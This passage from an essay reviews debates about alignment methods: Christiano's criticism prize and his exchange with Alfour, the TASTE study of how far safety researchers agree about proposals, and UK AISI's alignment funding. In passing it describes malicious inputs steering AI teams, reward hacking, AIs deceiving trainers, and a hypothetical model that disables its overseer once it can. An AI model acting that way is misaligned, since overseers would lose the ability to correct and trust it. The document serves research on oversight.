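The remaining $3,000 went to Eric Langlois. Christiano hoped to make a team harder to manipulate than any of its members by showing each member only a tiny piece of the input. Langlois pointed out that systems made of simple parts can often run any program if given the right input. Hackers exploit this in ordinary software by chaining together fragments of a program's existing code to make it do what they want, without adding any code of their own. A malicious input might steer a whole team in the same way without any member seeing anything wrong. Saunders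 added that members who see so little may also be worse at noticing such an input.

Christiano wrote that the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where he could explain his research better, but he announced no change to the method.

A reader once asked Christiano which arguments had changed his plans. He replied that an earlier comment by the same reader had made him lower his goals for making teams resistant to manipulation. A post by Jessica Taylor had left him very sceptical of one way to repair an idealised method of prediction, and arguments from Taylor and others at MIRI had made him pessimistic about a technique he had proposed for making AI systems robust. None of this criticism used heavy mathematics. Christiano doubted that a proof alone would convince him, because a critic has so much freedom in choosing how to formalise the problem.

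By his own account, informal criticism had already led him to narrow one part of his programme and lose confidence in others before he offered any money. The prize may have had less effect because it required entrants to show that every natural repair fails, which is a research project, and the contest closed within weeks.

### Christiano and Alfour

In December 2022 Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the alignment company Conjecture, met on Slack to find out why they disagreed. Christiano expected AI companies to put 5% to 50% of their investment into alignment, and Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano suspected that Alfour would not count much of the spending as real alignment work. Alfour agreed and said spending was therefore a poor measure.

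Alfour thought alignment researchers would struggle to get useful feedback, because ideas such as corrigibility are too big and abstract to study directly and people are bad at breaking them down. Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous, and test whether their remedies worked. He thought there was a better than even chance that they could study AIs that deceive their trainers in the same way, if such AIs became a problem.

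Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Christiano described training an AI to make plans and using another AI to help judge them. Alfour asked how the judge could assess plans more complex and dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked why the planner would handle such plans if the judge could not. Alfour had not realised that Christiano meant the two to be parts of one model, trained on the same data.

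Alfour still worried about what happens outside the model. An AI that keeps notes on the internet may store knowledge where inspecting its network won't reveal it, and a collection of AIs and tools may do something that none of them represents internally. Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano on a similar point in 2018. Christiano accepted that even an AI with pencil and paper could think in ways that the AI alone could not, and broadly agreed that the usual training and inspection methods would not remove this risk. But he expected an overseer who judges a plan by its consequences to take this risk into account, and asked why the overseer would miss it.

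Christiano and Alfour cleared up a confusion and found a real disagreement, but they did not settle on an experiment. Christiano came close when he described a result he thought would alarm AI companies, in which a model behaves well while its overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it can, with no failed attempts in between. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade anyone.

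### Why criticism often had little effect

Some critics gave experimenters nothing to test. Yudkowsky, for example, warned that aligned parts may not make an aligned whole, but he offered neither an experiment nor a worked example. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues could check their objection about probes with a simple experiment, and Carey included a worked example with his objection about the off switch.

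A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested an experiment to test the objection that even one round of amplification might fail to preserve good behaviour in extreme situations. The experiment would alter AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, whose training depends on a fixed calculation of who has won. An experimenter could replace this calculation with a judge who sees only part of the board, or whom the program can influence, and see whether training becomes unstable.

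The critics also complained that the builders' proposals were too vague to refute. Yudkowsky wrote in 2018 that Christiano's plan had many free variables, that answers to one objection seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he could not see any one version in which the whole scheme worked. Christiano partly conceded this when he announced the prize. He warned that because he had not articulated his ideas clearly, it might be hard to explain what was wrong with them even if they were totally wrong-headed.

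Debate's theorems had explicit assumptions, so Barnes and Christiano could say which assumption real debaters would violate. Amplification had no comparable theorem, which made it harder to criticise.

Making a criticism precise did not help when the two sides disagreed about what counts as failure. Barnes and the developers of prover-estimator debate, for example, disagreed about whether the method's loss of completeness was a failure. People disagree in much the same way over whether to use Christiano's worst-case standard or Leike's more practical one.

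Yudkowsky blames the incentive to publish. Many debate experiments did use ready-made questions that excluded the hard case, but experimenters need known answers to score a judge, whatever their motives. Several groups also published results that counted against their own methods, including Ought's reports on its relay and film reviews and the Berkeley group's file-deletion example. Incentives may well have influenced which experiments people ran, but comparing published studies can't separate their influence from that of convenience. A list of the experiments each group rejected, with reasons, would be more useful.

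Soares's explanation, which blames nobody, is that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Those able to lead research follow their own intuitions, and with so many directions to explore, each new leader tends to choose a different one. Helpers might double a leader's speed, he thinks, but Wentworth's arrival did not really speed up either Yudkowsky or Christiano. If every approach needed 30 years, recruiting more leaders would not shorten the wait. If he is right, a criticism of one person's programme would also be of little use to anyone else.

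That describes amplification fairly well, but not the later work on debate or value learning. Brown-Cohen, Irving, Li and their co-authors have built on a shared line of protocols. Several groups have worked from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which others can extend without sharing the intuitions of the people who proved it.

Jungwon Byun of Ought wanted better ways to register progress, beyond advance predictions. She asked what shared standards and an institutional memory would look like, and whether more structure might lead researchers away from the truth. Wentworth answered that existing real-world examples provide far more evidence than any other source, for far less effort, and that a method that made little use of them would be orders of magnitude slower. But people can pick such examples afterwards to suit their side. Shah had written down his forecast before Ought's relay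 began, so he could later show that he had expected its poor result.

### Judging a proposal before anyone tests it

Criticism can also fail because the people who hear it are bad at judging research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree when judging such plans. They recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 experiment proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

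Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and afterwards 49%. Discussion seemed to increase agreement only where the researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, though these figures rest on just 76 and 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues always compared researchers from different pairs, so two people could not raise the figure just by persuading each other.

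To test AI models, they kept the pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on these 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested in August 2026, agreed on 60%, and nearly all the others were close to chance. One reason is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed on 69%.

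The gap between 60% and 77% suggests that confident experts share some standards that the models had not learned. But 77% is a rate of agreement on pairs chosen because the answer seemed clear to somebody. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so researchers could agree and still be wrong. The 53% is more informative for ordinary pairs of proposals, and it means that one reader's opinion is a poor guide to another's.

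The researchers also had only 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that they had enough resources to form a considered opinion. People who spend months on a method may well judge it better.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement. About 37% were reasons that conversation can often clear up, such as a misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty matter. Christiano and Alfour had encountered a similar mix of reasons, and talking resolved only the misunderstandings.

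A single criticism may be easier to judge than a whole proposal. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques on subjects including AI safety and ethics. They argue that people who cannot agree on a conclusion can often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

One of their examples is an attempt to derive a moral claim from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what she believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is that the "ought" comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

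If critiques of alignment methods are like this one, experts should be able to tell a sound counterexample from a bad one even when they disagree about the method. The evidence for this is still limited, because Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are partly subjective, and at least 444 of the critiques have only one rating.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the soundness of machine-learning proposals before anyone does the work. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. The reviewers had seen the completed papers, so they knew more than someone choosing between plans, but their scores are still opinions.

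*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that when AI agents do alignment research under pressure to satisfy reviewers, their remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to catch.

### Paying for theory and experiment together

The UK AI Security Institute tries to give theorists and experimenters parts of the same problem. Its alignment team sketches the argument a developer would need to make that a system is safe, looks for gaps in it, and turns those gaps into questions for specialists who may never have worked on alignment. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes how this breaks a large safety problem into testable components.

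Obfuscated arguments are one of the gaps. According to *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, they are the reason theory does not predict that debate will produce even approximately honest systems. Solving the problem would still leave a small error rate, and a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to choose where the errors occur.

UK AISI's grant programme covers both theoretical and experimental work. *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results, and *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for measurable tasks that capture conceptual problems. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate because the institute's teams and collaborators had focused on those areas.

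The fund opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers assessed them, so criticism could change a project before it started.

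None of the three projects that UK AISI singled out tests debate. The closest is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. The announcement contains no findings. It promised another round of applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

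The institute's own theoretical work has gone further. Prover-estimator debate, which Irving co-developed, could replace one of the assumptions in the institute's 2025 safety case sketch, but the corresponding experiment, on arguments with hidden flaws, has not yet been done.

The grants could also provide the evidence about judgement that TASTE lacks. Before results arrive, reviewers could write down what they expect each of the 60 projects to find, and which findings would make them change or drop a method. The institute could also fund a few randomly chosen projects from the 41 rejected finalists and see whether they do worse than the ones it selected.
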